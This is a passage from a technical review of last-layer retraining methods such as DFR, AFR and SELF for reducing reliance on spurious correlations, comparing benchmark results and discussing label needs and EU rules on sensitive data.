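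One conflicting example would be enough to produce these constraints. Equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting examples matter because a real last layer may never get close to the smallest-norm solution. Hill and colleagues measured convergence and found it extremely slow. It therefore helps if training favors the core feature from the start. If the features agree in 95% of cases, the first gradient step from zero weights is proportional to (1, 4.5), with the core feature listed first, so the shortcut gains weight faster. On balanced data the step is proportional to (1, 0). By symmetry, no later step gives the shortcut any weight either, so stopping early does no harm.

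All of this requires the encoder's output to contain information about c. If it contained information only about s, no last layer could do better than chance on balanced data.

### Why held-out data work better

The training set already contains minority examples, so one could refit the last layer on a balanced subset of it instead of a held-out set. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this, along with a variant in which they removed the minority groups from the encoder's training data and used them only for the refit. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

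| Encoder trained on | Last layer refitted on | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | Held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| All training data | Reused training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training data without minority groups | Training data, including the minority groups | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

When both refits used training data, an encoder trained without any minority examples gave better results after refitting on three of the four datasets than one trained on all of them. This is because a large network can memorise exceptions. After training, e(x) separates the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set by details peculiar to those pictures, as the private numbers did in the earlier example. A last layer fitted to the same pictures can rely on those details, which new pictures don't have. Kirichenko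 and colleagues plotted the encoder's outputs for Waterbirds and found that the minority groups had clearly different distributions in the reused training data and the test data, but matching ones when the encoder hadn't been trained on the refitting examples.

A more recent comparison also favors held-out data, but the advantage is much larger on Waterbirds than on CelebA. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, held their own encoder fixed and changed only the data for the balanced refit. Held-out data gave 92.5% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA, while reused training data gave 73.8% and 87.6%. They attribute the larger gap on Waterbirds to its smallest training group, which has 56 images, compared with 1,387 in CelebA. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because in the earlier results reuse did more harm on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also tuned the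 class weights when they reused training data, which may have limited the damage on Waterbirds.

### Benchmark results beside Group DRO

When DFR appeared in 2022, the standard of comparison was group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues had adapted for large networks. It trains the whole network, and in place of the average loss it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

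max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(p(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in group g.

Switching abruptly between groups would make training unstable, so the algorithm, as Delzer and Bender explain, updates the network on all groups at once and gives each group a weight that grows while its loss is high. It can also add a term proportional to 1/√n_g to each group's loss, which gives small groups more priority because the network tends to generalise worse on them. The method can fail if a large network memorises every training example, since all the group losses then approach zero and no group stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with a strong penalty on the weights or with early stopping. The method also needs a group label for every training example.

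Kirichenko and colleagues reported these accuracies, with the worst group first and the weighted average second.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

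DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points on CelebA and by 9 to 18 points on the other three datasets. It used group labels only for the validation set, and did about as well as Group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it was three points worse.

The comparison slightly favors DFR, because DFR fits the last layer to validation data that Group DRO uses only for choosing settings. The variant that removed minority groups from the encoder's training data offers a fairer comparison, since it fits nothing to the validation set. It equalled Group DRO on CelebA but fell 1.5 points short on Waterbirds and three to five points short on the two text datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone with group-labelled data should use it to improve the model and not just to tune it, which is sensible advice for practitioners but doesn't make the comparison even.

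In a control experiment to isolate the effect of the balanced data, Kirichenko and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and trained a whole network on only the small balanced validation set. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. DFR's first step, ordinary training on thousands of biased images, therefore added about four points on each dataset, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the gap between DFR and ordinary training.

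The balanced data also account for most of the difference between the two remedies on Waterbirds. With a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Mehta and colleagues got 69.7% worst-group accuracy by fitting the last layer to the biased training set, whereas a last layer fitted to balanced data gave 88.7%. Neither encoder was trained on Waterbirds, so the 19-point difference comes mainly from the last layer and the data used to fit it.

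### The cost in average accuracy

DFR lowered average accuracy by four to five points on three datasets and by less than one point on MultiNLI. Some loss is expected because the average reflects the training mix, where the shortcut usually predicts the correct label.

Refitting the last layer on balanced CelebA data made the model misclassify roughly ten other people for every additional blond man it classified correctly. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, so classifying another 41% of them correctly adds only about a third of a point to average accuracy, but the average fell by four points. Part of this drop is probably unrelated to gender. Half of the people in a balanced set are blond, compared with 15% in the training data, so the new last layer will classify people of either gender as blond more often. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error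 is and on who will use the model.

A refit can also leave some reliance on the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network to sort pictures into nine broad categories, using training pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds. The network still assigned 11.2% of new pictures with swapped backgrounds to the background's category instead of the object's, compared with 14.8% when the last layer was fitted to ordinary pictures.

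### Does specialised training give better features?

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested the common assumption that methods such as Group DRO work because they teach the encoder better features. They trained encoders with ordinary training, with Group DRO, and with two simpler methods that give more weight to rare groups or rare classes. They then used DFR to refit each encoder's last layer on the same balanced data. If specialised training had taught an encoder more about the core feature, that encoder should still have performed better after the refit.

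Refitting the last layer mostly removed the advantage of specialised training methods over ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training, while Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no specialised method ended more than one or two points ahead of ordinary training. The refit also failed to improve the best Group DRO networks, except on a set of satellite images where the refitting data were more recent than the training data. Group DRO had apparently already produced a nearly optimal last layer, but it required training the whole network with group labels throughout.

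Early stopping and weight penalties, which Group DRO depends on, also seem to act mainly on the last layer. Many Group DRO networks did badly if training ran too long, but refitting the last layer largely restored their performance, so the encoder still held the information about the core feature. In ordinary training, penalising large weights also seemed to affect mainly the last layer. On CelebA, the network trained without this penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit, about five points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards.

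The choice of network and its pretraining mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and found that those with the highest average accuracy before the refit also tended to have the highest worst-group accuracy after it. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA using only ordinary training and DFR.

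Training on the biased data sometimes barely improved these scores. One version of ConvNeXt Large scored 94.0% on Waterbirds without any training on the dataset before the refit, and 94.3% with it. The larger ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of bird, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method improves features. Training on the biased data helped more on CelebA, where it raised the best result from 88.3% to 92.2%. In many of the CelebA networks, gender became harder to predict from the encoder's output during training on the biased data, even though gender was a useful shortcut.

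Chest X-rays were an exception, because DFR often failed to improve the networks trained on them. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, which appears in most of the positive images. Izmailov and colleagues take the lack of improvement as a sign that ordinary training had already weighted the features correctly. The encoders might instead have lacked the information needed to do better, in which case a refit would also change little. The exception matters because the X-rays were the only medical dataset among the six, and the only one whose images resemble those in the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues.

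Wang and colleagues found the same levelling effect in 2026 when they compared four versions of their method for training an encoder. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy differed by 12.2 points between the versions before a balanced refit and by 1.25 points after it. On CivilComments, the spread shrank from 10 points to 0.3. A network's accuracy before the refit is evidently a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards, so they saved several copies of the network during training, refitted each one, and then chose between them. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.9% with a single copy to between 89% and 90%.

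### Newer networks and recent comparisons

Better networks do not appear to make the refit unnecessary. Izmailov and colleagues found no clear difference in shortcut learning between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and had at first seemed less prone to shortcuts. Without any correction, ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network, scored 88.9% on the worst group in Waterbirds, and the best-known transformer result was 89.3%. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reached the same conclusion with more recent designs. Newer networks coped better with shortcuts than older ones, but the best transformer and the best convolutional network both scored about 52% on the worst group when tuned in the same way.

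The gender shortcut in CelebA has been particularly persistent. None of the 78 networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on the dataset exceeded 51% accuracy on the worst group before their last layers were refit.

Correcting the last layer still helps a transformer on Waterbirds. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) edits the last layer to neutralise shortcut features instead of refitting it. In ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, this raised worst-group accuracy from 89.3% to 93.6% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points. In the same experiments, ordinary training reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. This is so far above every other result for ordinary training that the task or the groups were probably different.

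DFR remains a strong baseline. Hill and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that it still performs best among methods that retrain the last layer. In a comparison that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, DFR's worst-group accuracy averages 83.8% over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.4% for Group DRO and 87.0% for their own method, ProME. However, the scores for the older methods, including DFR, come from the original papers and not from new tests.

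ProME is also partly a development of DFR, because it ends with a balanced refit of the last layer. Nearly all of its lead over DFR comes from CivilComments, where it scored 78.7% and DFR scored 70.1%. On Waterbirds and CelebA the two are within a point of each other. It isn't clear that the encoder caused the gain on CivilComments, because the four versions differed little there after the refit. The refit also differs from DFR's, in that ProME keeps all the held-out examples and makes each group count equally, whereas DFR discards examples until the groups are the same size.

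Delzer and Bender reran DFR under much harder conditions. They trained small networks from random weights on 800 images, with only eight in each minority group. They had no images to spare for a held-out set, so they refitted the last layer on 32 of the training images, eight from each group. With gender as the shortcut for blond hair and two minority groups in the training data, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 72.7% to 73.1%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. Results on most of the other datasets were similarly modest. The most consistent method in their comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds generated images to the training data to enlarge the rare groups. It reached 79.1% on the same hair-colour task.

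Delzer and Bender tested a weakened form of DFR. They acknowledge that reusing training images probably made it less effective, and they also left out the L1 penalty, which had added five points on Waterbirds. It did much better on their one dataset with more minority examples, microscope images of ovarian follicles in which a follicle's size is a shortcut for its stage of growth. The refit used 93 images from each group. It raised average accuracy over the groups from 72.5% to 82.7%, about a point below counterfactual knowledge distillation. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method they tried.

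## What the second-stage data must contain

DFR needs a held-out set with a group label on every example. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that a refit could help without those labels. They split each benchmark's training data at random, trained the whole network on 95% of it and refitted the last layer on the other 5%. They gave each class equal weight in both steps but ignored the groups, so both parts had the same shortage of minority examples. Worst-group accuracy was 73.0% on CelebA and 77.9% on CivilComments, compared with 66.3% and 60.2% for class-balanced training of the whole network on all the data.

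LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" and could not explain it. Refitting on data the network had already seen gave almost no improvement (66.9% and 61.9%), so the held-out data seemed to matter even though they were no better balanced. On MultiNLI, the split lowered worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### An explanation that failed

Hill and colleagues, a group that includes LaBonte and Muthukumar, tried to explain the free lunch. Their first hypothesis started from neural collapse, which can occur late in training, when a network maps all the training images of a class to nearly the same list of numbers, the class average. The average for blond people comes mostly from blond women, so a last layer fitted to collapsed features would learn little about blond men. Held-out images don't collapse, because the network never trained on them. A new last layer fitted to their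 features would therefore learn how blond men differ from blond women, and gradient descent would push it towards the max-margin boundary, which under some conditions is also the best boundary for the worst group.

The measurements supported neither part. To track collapse, Hill and colleagues measured the ratio of the variation within classes to the variation between class averages, which reaches zero when collapse is complete. On all four benchmarks, the ratio fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

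The refitted last layer also remained well short of the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. This agrees with theory, in which the worst-case gap after t steps shrinks like log log t / log t, a quantity that falls by only about a third between a thousand steps and a million. Finally, the smallest margin in a group was a poor predictor of the group's test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. This is the weakest of the three tests, because a smallest margin depends on a single example.

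### Varying the group ratio

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that a refit helps when its data are better balanced than the training data. In both stages, they varied the group ratio (the size of the minority group divided by that of the majority group) from 0.05 to 1.0. They set each ratio by removing examples, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the data from both stages together, so that the refit did not benefit from having more data.

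The refit clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it tended to do worse when the ratio was lower. Refitting at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training a whole network at that ratio, most notably on CivilComments. The average correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. The direct comparisons are stronger evidence than the correlations, because two accuracies can rise and fall together without being similar.

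The same pattern appeared on the benchmarks with their usual group sizes. Without class balancing, refitting on a held-out set as imbalanced as the training set either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of the accuracy from ordinary training.

Most of the free lunch on CelebA and CivilComments therefore came from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by drawing the rarer label more often, which Hill and colleagues found can badly damage the training of a whole network on those two datasets. Refitting the last layer on class-balanced data brought the network back to about the level of the best class-balanced training, because fitting one linear layer to fixed features is much more stable than training the whole network.

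Some gains remain unexplained. LaBonte and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 77.4% by splitting the training data, although both parts were equally imbalanced. The gain may be luck, because they reported the best of four splits and the baseline had a standard deviation of three points. Hill and colleagues also found a few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments in which a refit beat every ordinarily trained network by at least one standard deviation. They suggest that it may matter which examples the held-out set contains.

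They conclude that retraining the last layers can help only to the extent that it improves the group ratio. DFR makes the groups equal in size, so its performance is probably the upper limit for last-layer methods that don't use group labels.

### Class balancing

The simplest way to approach group balance without group labels is to balance the classes, though how close this comes depends on the dataset. The table shows the smallest group's share of the held-out data before and after class balancing, calculated from the published group sizes. It also shows the worst-group accuracies that LaBonte and colleagues obtained by refitting on half of each validation set.

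| Dataset | Smallest group, before | Smallest group, after | Share if groups were equal | Refit, no balancing | Refit, balanced classes | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11% | 25% | 25% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 4.7% | 18.6% | 25% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

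Class balancing matches DFR where it also balances the groups. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so class balancing has no effect. In CelebA, class balancing more than triples the share of blond men, but 65% of the women in the rebalanced data are blond, compared with 11% of the men, so gender still predicts the label.

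### Using the first model's mistakes

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) goes further by giving more weight to examples that the first model predicts badly. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the whole network on 80% of the training data and refit the last layer on the other 20%, with weights

μᵢ ∝ β_y · exp(−γ p̂ᵢ).

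Here p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first model assigns to the correct label of example i, and β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples with that label. The constant γ controls how much extra weight badly predicted examples get. If γ is zero, the weights only balance the classes. A penalty on the distance between the new last layer and the old one limits the damage to the majority groups.

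For example, suppose there are 100 held-out waterbirds, 95 on water and 5 on land, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for each bird on water and 0.25 for each bird on land. With γ = 4.4, each bird on land gets exp(4.4 × 0.65), or about 17.5, times the weight of a bird on water. If each bird on water has a weight of 1, the five birds on land have a combined weight of 87 against 95 for the others, which is 48% of the total instead of 5%. On the real Waterbirds data, the same γ gave the two minority groups 46% of the weight.

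Qiu and colleagues could not balance CelebA this way at any value of γ. Blond women have the second-lowest accuracy of any group, but they share a label with blond men and outnumber them about 16 to 1. A blond woman gets the same weight as a blond man with the same p̂, so raising γ increases the weight of both groups. The researchers also trained a neural network to choose the best weights from the first model's predictions and the true labels, and it couldn't balance the groups either. AFR reached 82.0% accuracy on the worst group, while weights based on the true groups gave up to 86%. The predictions and labels therefore lack information needed to balance the groups, and a better formula using the same inputs would not solve the problem.

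### Selecting examples by disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues' selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) uses a different signal. It compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training and picks the held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. Only those examples need class labels, and the last layer then trains further on them from its existing weights. Because networks often learn a shortcut first, the predictions should differ most where the shortcut fails. The method would also work if the early copy relied on the shortcut less than the finished network, as seems to happen on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training.

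SELF needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, and sometimes as few as 20 examples. It reached 83.9% on CelebA, ten points above the class-balanced refit and three below DFR, and it matched DFR on MultiNLI. Selecting the examples the finished network misclassified did much worse on CivilComments, reaching 62.7% compared with 79.1% for selecting by disagreement. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the examples with the worst errors are often noisy or too hard to learn without changing the encoder. On MultiNLI, the refitted layer sometimes got none of its selected examples right.

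A random selection did surprisingly well, at 80.5% on CivilComments and 80.2% on CelebA. The CivilComments result fits the balance explanation, because class balancing alone nearly equalises the groups in that dataset. The CelebA result fits less easily, although its standard deviation was over six points.

### A method with no group labels at all

AFR and SELF don't fit the last layer to group labels, but their developers still used some to choose settings. Evidential alignment avoids even this. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, choose settings by the accuracy on the worst class. They first refit the last layer so that it outputs an amount of evidence for each class, eₖ ≥ 0, and compute the uncertainty

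u = K / (e₁ + … + e_K + K),

where K is the number of classes. With no evidence u is 1, and with evidence of 6 and 2 for two classes it is 0.2. A further class-balanced refit gives correctly classified examples a weight of 1 and misclassified ones a weight of u.

Because u can't exceed 1, Ye and colleagues' formula never weights an error more heavily than a correct prediction, although they describe it as giving misclassified examples extra weight. It gives less weight to confident errors, some of which may be due to wrong labels. The improvement in group balance must come from the class balancing or another part of the procedure, unless their code differs from the formula.

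The results are still good, at 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 80.2% on CivilComments and 74.5% on MultiNLI. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, with groups defined by race, sex and whether the scan had a finding, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% with ordinary training to 73.6%, about the same as with DFR (72.7%) and AFR (72.4%). Average accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points with all three methods. The three perform similarly despite using very different information about the groups, so much of the gain probably came from predicting the rarer diagnostic label more often for everyone.

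These results are mostly consistent with the limit Hill and colleagues proposed. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, none of these methods beats DFR by more than the variation between runs. On MultiNLI, however, evidential alignment is almost four points ahead of LaBonte and colleagues' version of DFR, though level with the 74.7% Kirichenko and colleagues reported for DFR. ProME doesn't test the limit, because Wang and colleagues use group labels for its refit.

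### Why equal weights need not be best

MultiNLI may be an exception because equal groups are not the best mix for it. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the group ratio approached 1. They explain this by citing earlier work that found the best mix for that dataset has more of the majority groups. If so, DFR is an upper limit only on datasets where equal groups are close to optimal.

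With few examples, the best weights can depart from equality in the other direction. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse a last layer fitted to two classes, the rarer of which makes up a share π of the data. The usual remedy multiplies the loss on the rarer class by (1 − π)/π, which gives both classes the same total weight. If d is the number of features, n the number of examples and δ = d/n, they prove that the weight that equalises the two error rates is

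ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ).

With π = 0.2, the usual weight is 4. With five examples per feature, δ = 0.2 and the formula gives 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. The correction disappears as n grows. Once δ reaches 2π (0.4 here), no finite weight equalises the errors.

Overfitting explains the correction. A layer with many features can fit a heavily weighted example partly by using its noise, which lowers the loss without moving the boundary to where it would classify new examples correctly. This is a milder form of the failure of weighting that Sagawa and colleagues found in large networks.

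According to the theory, weighting examples is also better than discarding them as DFR does, because discarding reduces n. In the same example, cutting the larger class down to the size of the smaller one raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give a worst-class error of 9.1% after discarding and 5.5% with the optimal weight.

Stromberg and colleagues assume Gaussian features and a squared-error loss, and study classes rather than groups. They tested the formula on real networks, including one that detects straight hair in CelebA, a label that 21% of the images have. Three directions contained 99% of the variance in the encoder's output, so they set d to 3. With only 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8, which led to much better worst-class accuracy. With 1,000 examples, the two weights are almost the same,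 and neither was optimal. If other encoders also use so few directions, the correction will hardly matter for a balanced set of several hundred examples, but it could matter for a hospital with a few dozen.

Experiments with group weights have had mixed results. LaBonte and colleagues compared keeping all the held-out data and sampling the groups equally with discarding data until the groups were equal in size. Keeping everything was 2.6 points better on CivilComments and 2.5 on MultiNLI, but 1.1 points worse on CelebA. Hill and colleagues also found that discarding data was consistently better on CelebA. More elaborate weights have gained little on average so far. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, GSR, which weights each example by its estimated influence, averages only 0.1 points more than DFR over three benchmarks.

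### How many labels, and how accurate

Refitting a last layer takes surprisingly few minority examples. LaBonte and colleagues began with a balanced CelebA set of 92 people per group and gradually replaced the blond men with blond women. The first quarter of the worst-group data (23 blond men in CelebA) gave 67% of the total gain over ordinary training, averaged over the four benchmarks. Some of that gain came from class balancing alone. On Waterbirds, results became erratic with fewer than ten examples from the worst groups.

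Very small group-labeled sets are more useful for choosing settings than for fitting weights. With group labels for only five Waterbirds images, Qiu and colleagues could tune AFR almost as well as with the full validation set. DFR fitted to those five images did worse than ordinary training, though it overtook AFR on CelebA once more labels were available.

Finding the examples can take more work than labelling them. Blond men are so rare in CelebA that finding 92 of them by random search would mean checking about 10,800 photographs. If hair colour is already known, only about 1,600 photographs of blond people need checking. Each further attribute multiplies the number of groups and makes the smallest groups rarer.

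Errors in the group labels mostly affect the small groups. If annotators recorded the wrong gender for a random 2% of people in CelebA, about 460 blond women would join the 1,360 correctly labeled blond men, and a quarter of the supposed blond men would be women. With 5% errors, nearly half would be women. LaBonte and colleagues made the same substitution on purpose and found that most of the benefit came from the first quarter of the real minority examples, so random errors of this size should do fairly little harm. Errors that depend on appearance could do more, because they would remove a particular kind of person from the group.

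Methods based on the first model's mistakes are vulnerable to wrong class labels instead. If someone has mislabelled a picture of a bird, the first model may give the recorded label a probability of only 0.02. At γ = 4.4, AFR would then weight that picture 48 times as heavily as one whose recorded label has a probability of 0.9, before any adjustment for class size.

Balancing recorded groups does nothing about a shortcut based on an attribute that nobody recorded. AFR and SELF might still pick out the people for whom that shortcut fails, but without labels for the attribute, nobody can measure whether retraining helped them.

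### European law on collecting sensitive data

Some group labels are also legally difficult to collect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has extended this exception since 27 July 2026. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the processing must be strictly necessary for detecting or mitigating bias.

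The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 that the permission cover providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, with appropriate safeguards, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. The EU's data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The permission is now in Article 4a. Apart from this article and one other, the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so anyone who collects group labels must still meet the GDPR's remaining duties.

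Article 4a is easy to confuse with a proposed change to the GDPR. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that Article 4a concerns the deliberate use of sensitive data to counter bias, while the GDPR proposal concerns sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. The GDPR changes are not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (Rudl, 2026).

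The words "strictly necessary" probably favour last-layer retraining over Group DRO, because it needs group labels for a few hundred people rather than the whole training set. They may also require a developer to try methods without group labels first. Collecting data on race would be hard to justify for a problem like CivilComments, where balancing the classes came within two points of DFR. The case for collecting sensitive data would be much stronger for a problem like CelebA, where the gap was 13 points and Qiu and colleagues found that predictions and class labels lacked the information needed to balance the groups.

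## What frozen layers cannot repair, and when to retrain more of them

Better refitting data can't help if the encoder doesn't give the last layer a usable version of the core feature. In the earlier two-feature example, the last layer received c and 5s as separate numbers, so a balanced refit could use c and ignore the shortcut. Suppose instead that the encoder passes on only their sum, m = c + 5s, and that the label still equals c.

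| Shortcut s | Label c | Mixture m |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −6 |
| −1 | +1 | −4 |
| +1 | −1 | +4 |
| +1 | +1 | +6 |

The labels alternate as m increases. A linear layer that receives a single number can only apply one threshold, predicting one label above it and the other below. It therefore gets at least one of the four groups entirely wrong, however well balanced its data are.

The information about c is still in m, because the sign of m gives s, and subtracting 5s from m leaves c. This calculation isn't linear, so the head would need at least one hidden layer. If the encoder passed on only the sign of m, no head could recover c, so the encoder would have to change. A small change would be enough in this example, because m becomes c once the encoder stops adding the shortcut.

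A linear layer can also recover c if the encoder outputs a second mixture of c and s. If the two outputs are c + 5s and c − 5s, their sum is 2c. If they are c + 5s and c + 4s, the last layer can still compute 5(c + 4s) − 4(c + 5s) = c, but the weights of 5 and −4 magnify any noise in the outputs, and DFR's penalty on large weights discourages such weights. Real encoders output hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a linear layer will usually recover some of c, but how much has to be measured.

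### When the core feature can be decoded

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the point where a refit fails, using stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. They trained a small network from random weights on images whose top half agreed with the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, then fitted a new last layer to balanced images.

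With perfect agreement, the original networks scored 0% on their worst group in all three tasks. The refit restored high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks. With 99% agreement, it came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom halves alone, even for cars and trucks, because the 1% of exceptions was enough for the encoder to learn a difficult core feature that it otherwise missed.

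High accuracy after a refit does not prove that the encoder learned the core feature from the biased data. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained encoders on the top digits alone, then refitted the last layer on balanced stacked images. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% for telling 7s from 9s, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. The encoders had not been trained on pictures of clothes, but features that detect the strokes of a digit apparently also work for simple pictures of clothes. Under perfect agreement, encoders trained on complete images did clearly better than this on the 7s and 9s, with 99%, but no better on clothing or vehicles.

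Refitting is therefore most likely to fail when the shortcut is much simpler than the core feature and has no exceptions in the training data. Most shortcuts based on sensitive attributes have exceptions in real data. Pretraining can make up for missing exceptions, as it probably did on Waterbirds.

### Texture and shape

Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by their texture. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. A model's shape bias is the share of these pictures that it classifies by outline. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to raise shape bias by refitting the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which an image-processing method has replaced the original textures. The table compares their results with those from training whole networks on the same data.

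| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary images | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer, stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer, both kinds of image | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network, both kinds of image | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network, stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |

Refitting the last layer on stylised images increased shape bias by about a fifth as much as training the whole network did. The encoder evidently held some information about shape, but a linear layer could extract much less from it than a network could learn from scratch.

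The choice of training images mattered as much as the choice of layers. Training the whole network on a mixture of images with and without their original textures gave a shape bias of 34.7%, about four points more than refitting the last layer on the same mixture. Training the whole network made a large difference only when all the training images lacked their original textures, and doing so lowered accuracy on ordinary images by almost 16 points.

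Retraining the whole network had a clearer advantage on pictures degraded by blur, noise and similar corruptions. Training the whole network on both kinds of image raised accuracy on these pictures from 39.8% to 45.7%, while retraining only the last layer on the same mixture raised it to 40.7%. Noise affects the features that the last layer receives, so new weights in that layer can do little about it.

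### A shortcut in skin images

In a public collection of skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), 8,349 of the 17,881 benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin. None of the 2,513 malignant cases do, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether DFR corrects this. They pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group, and refitted the last layer on 60 images from each group.

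| Group | Ordinary training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Much of this change probably has little to do with patches. Among images without a patch, the refitted model detected more cancers but raised more false alarms, and the average of its accuracies on malignant and benign images rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. About 12% of the training images were malignant, but half of the refitting images were, so the new last layer should predict cancer more often. Benign lesions without a patch became the worst group after refitting, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose from 64.4% to 77.7%.

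The results for pasted patches are also hard to interpret. Before the refit, the model did equally well on malignant images with and without a patch, although a pasted patch should have made them look benign. After the refit, it did 13 points better on those with a patch. Every real patch was on a benign lesion and every pasted one was on a malignant lesion. If real and pasted patches look different, the new last layer could have learned to tell them apart, which would be a new shortcut, and the experiment can't rule this out.

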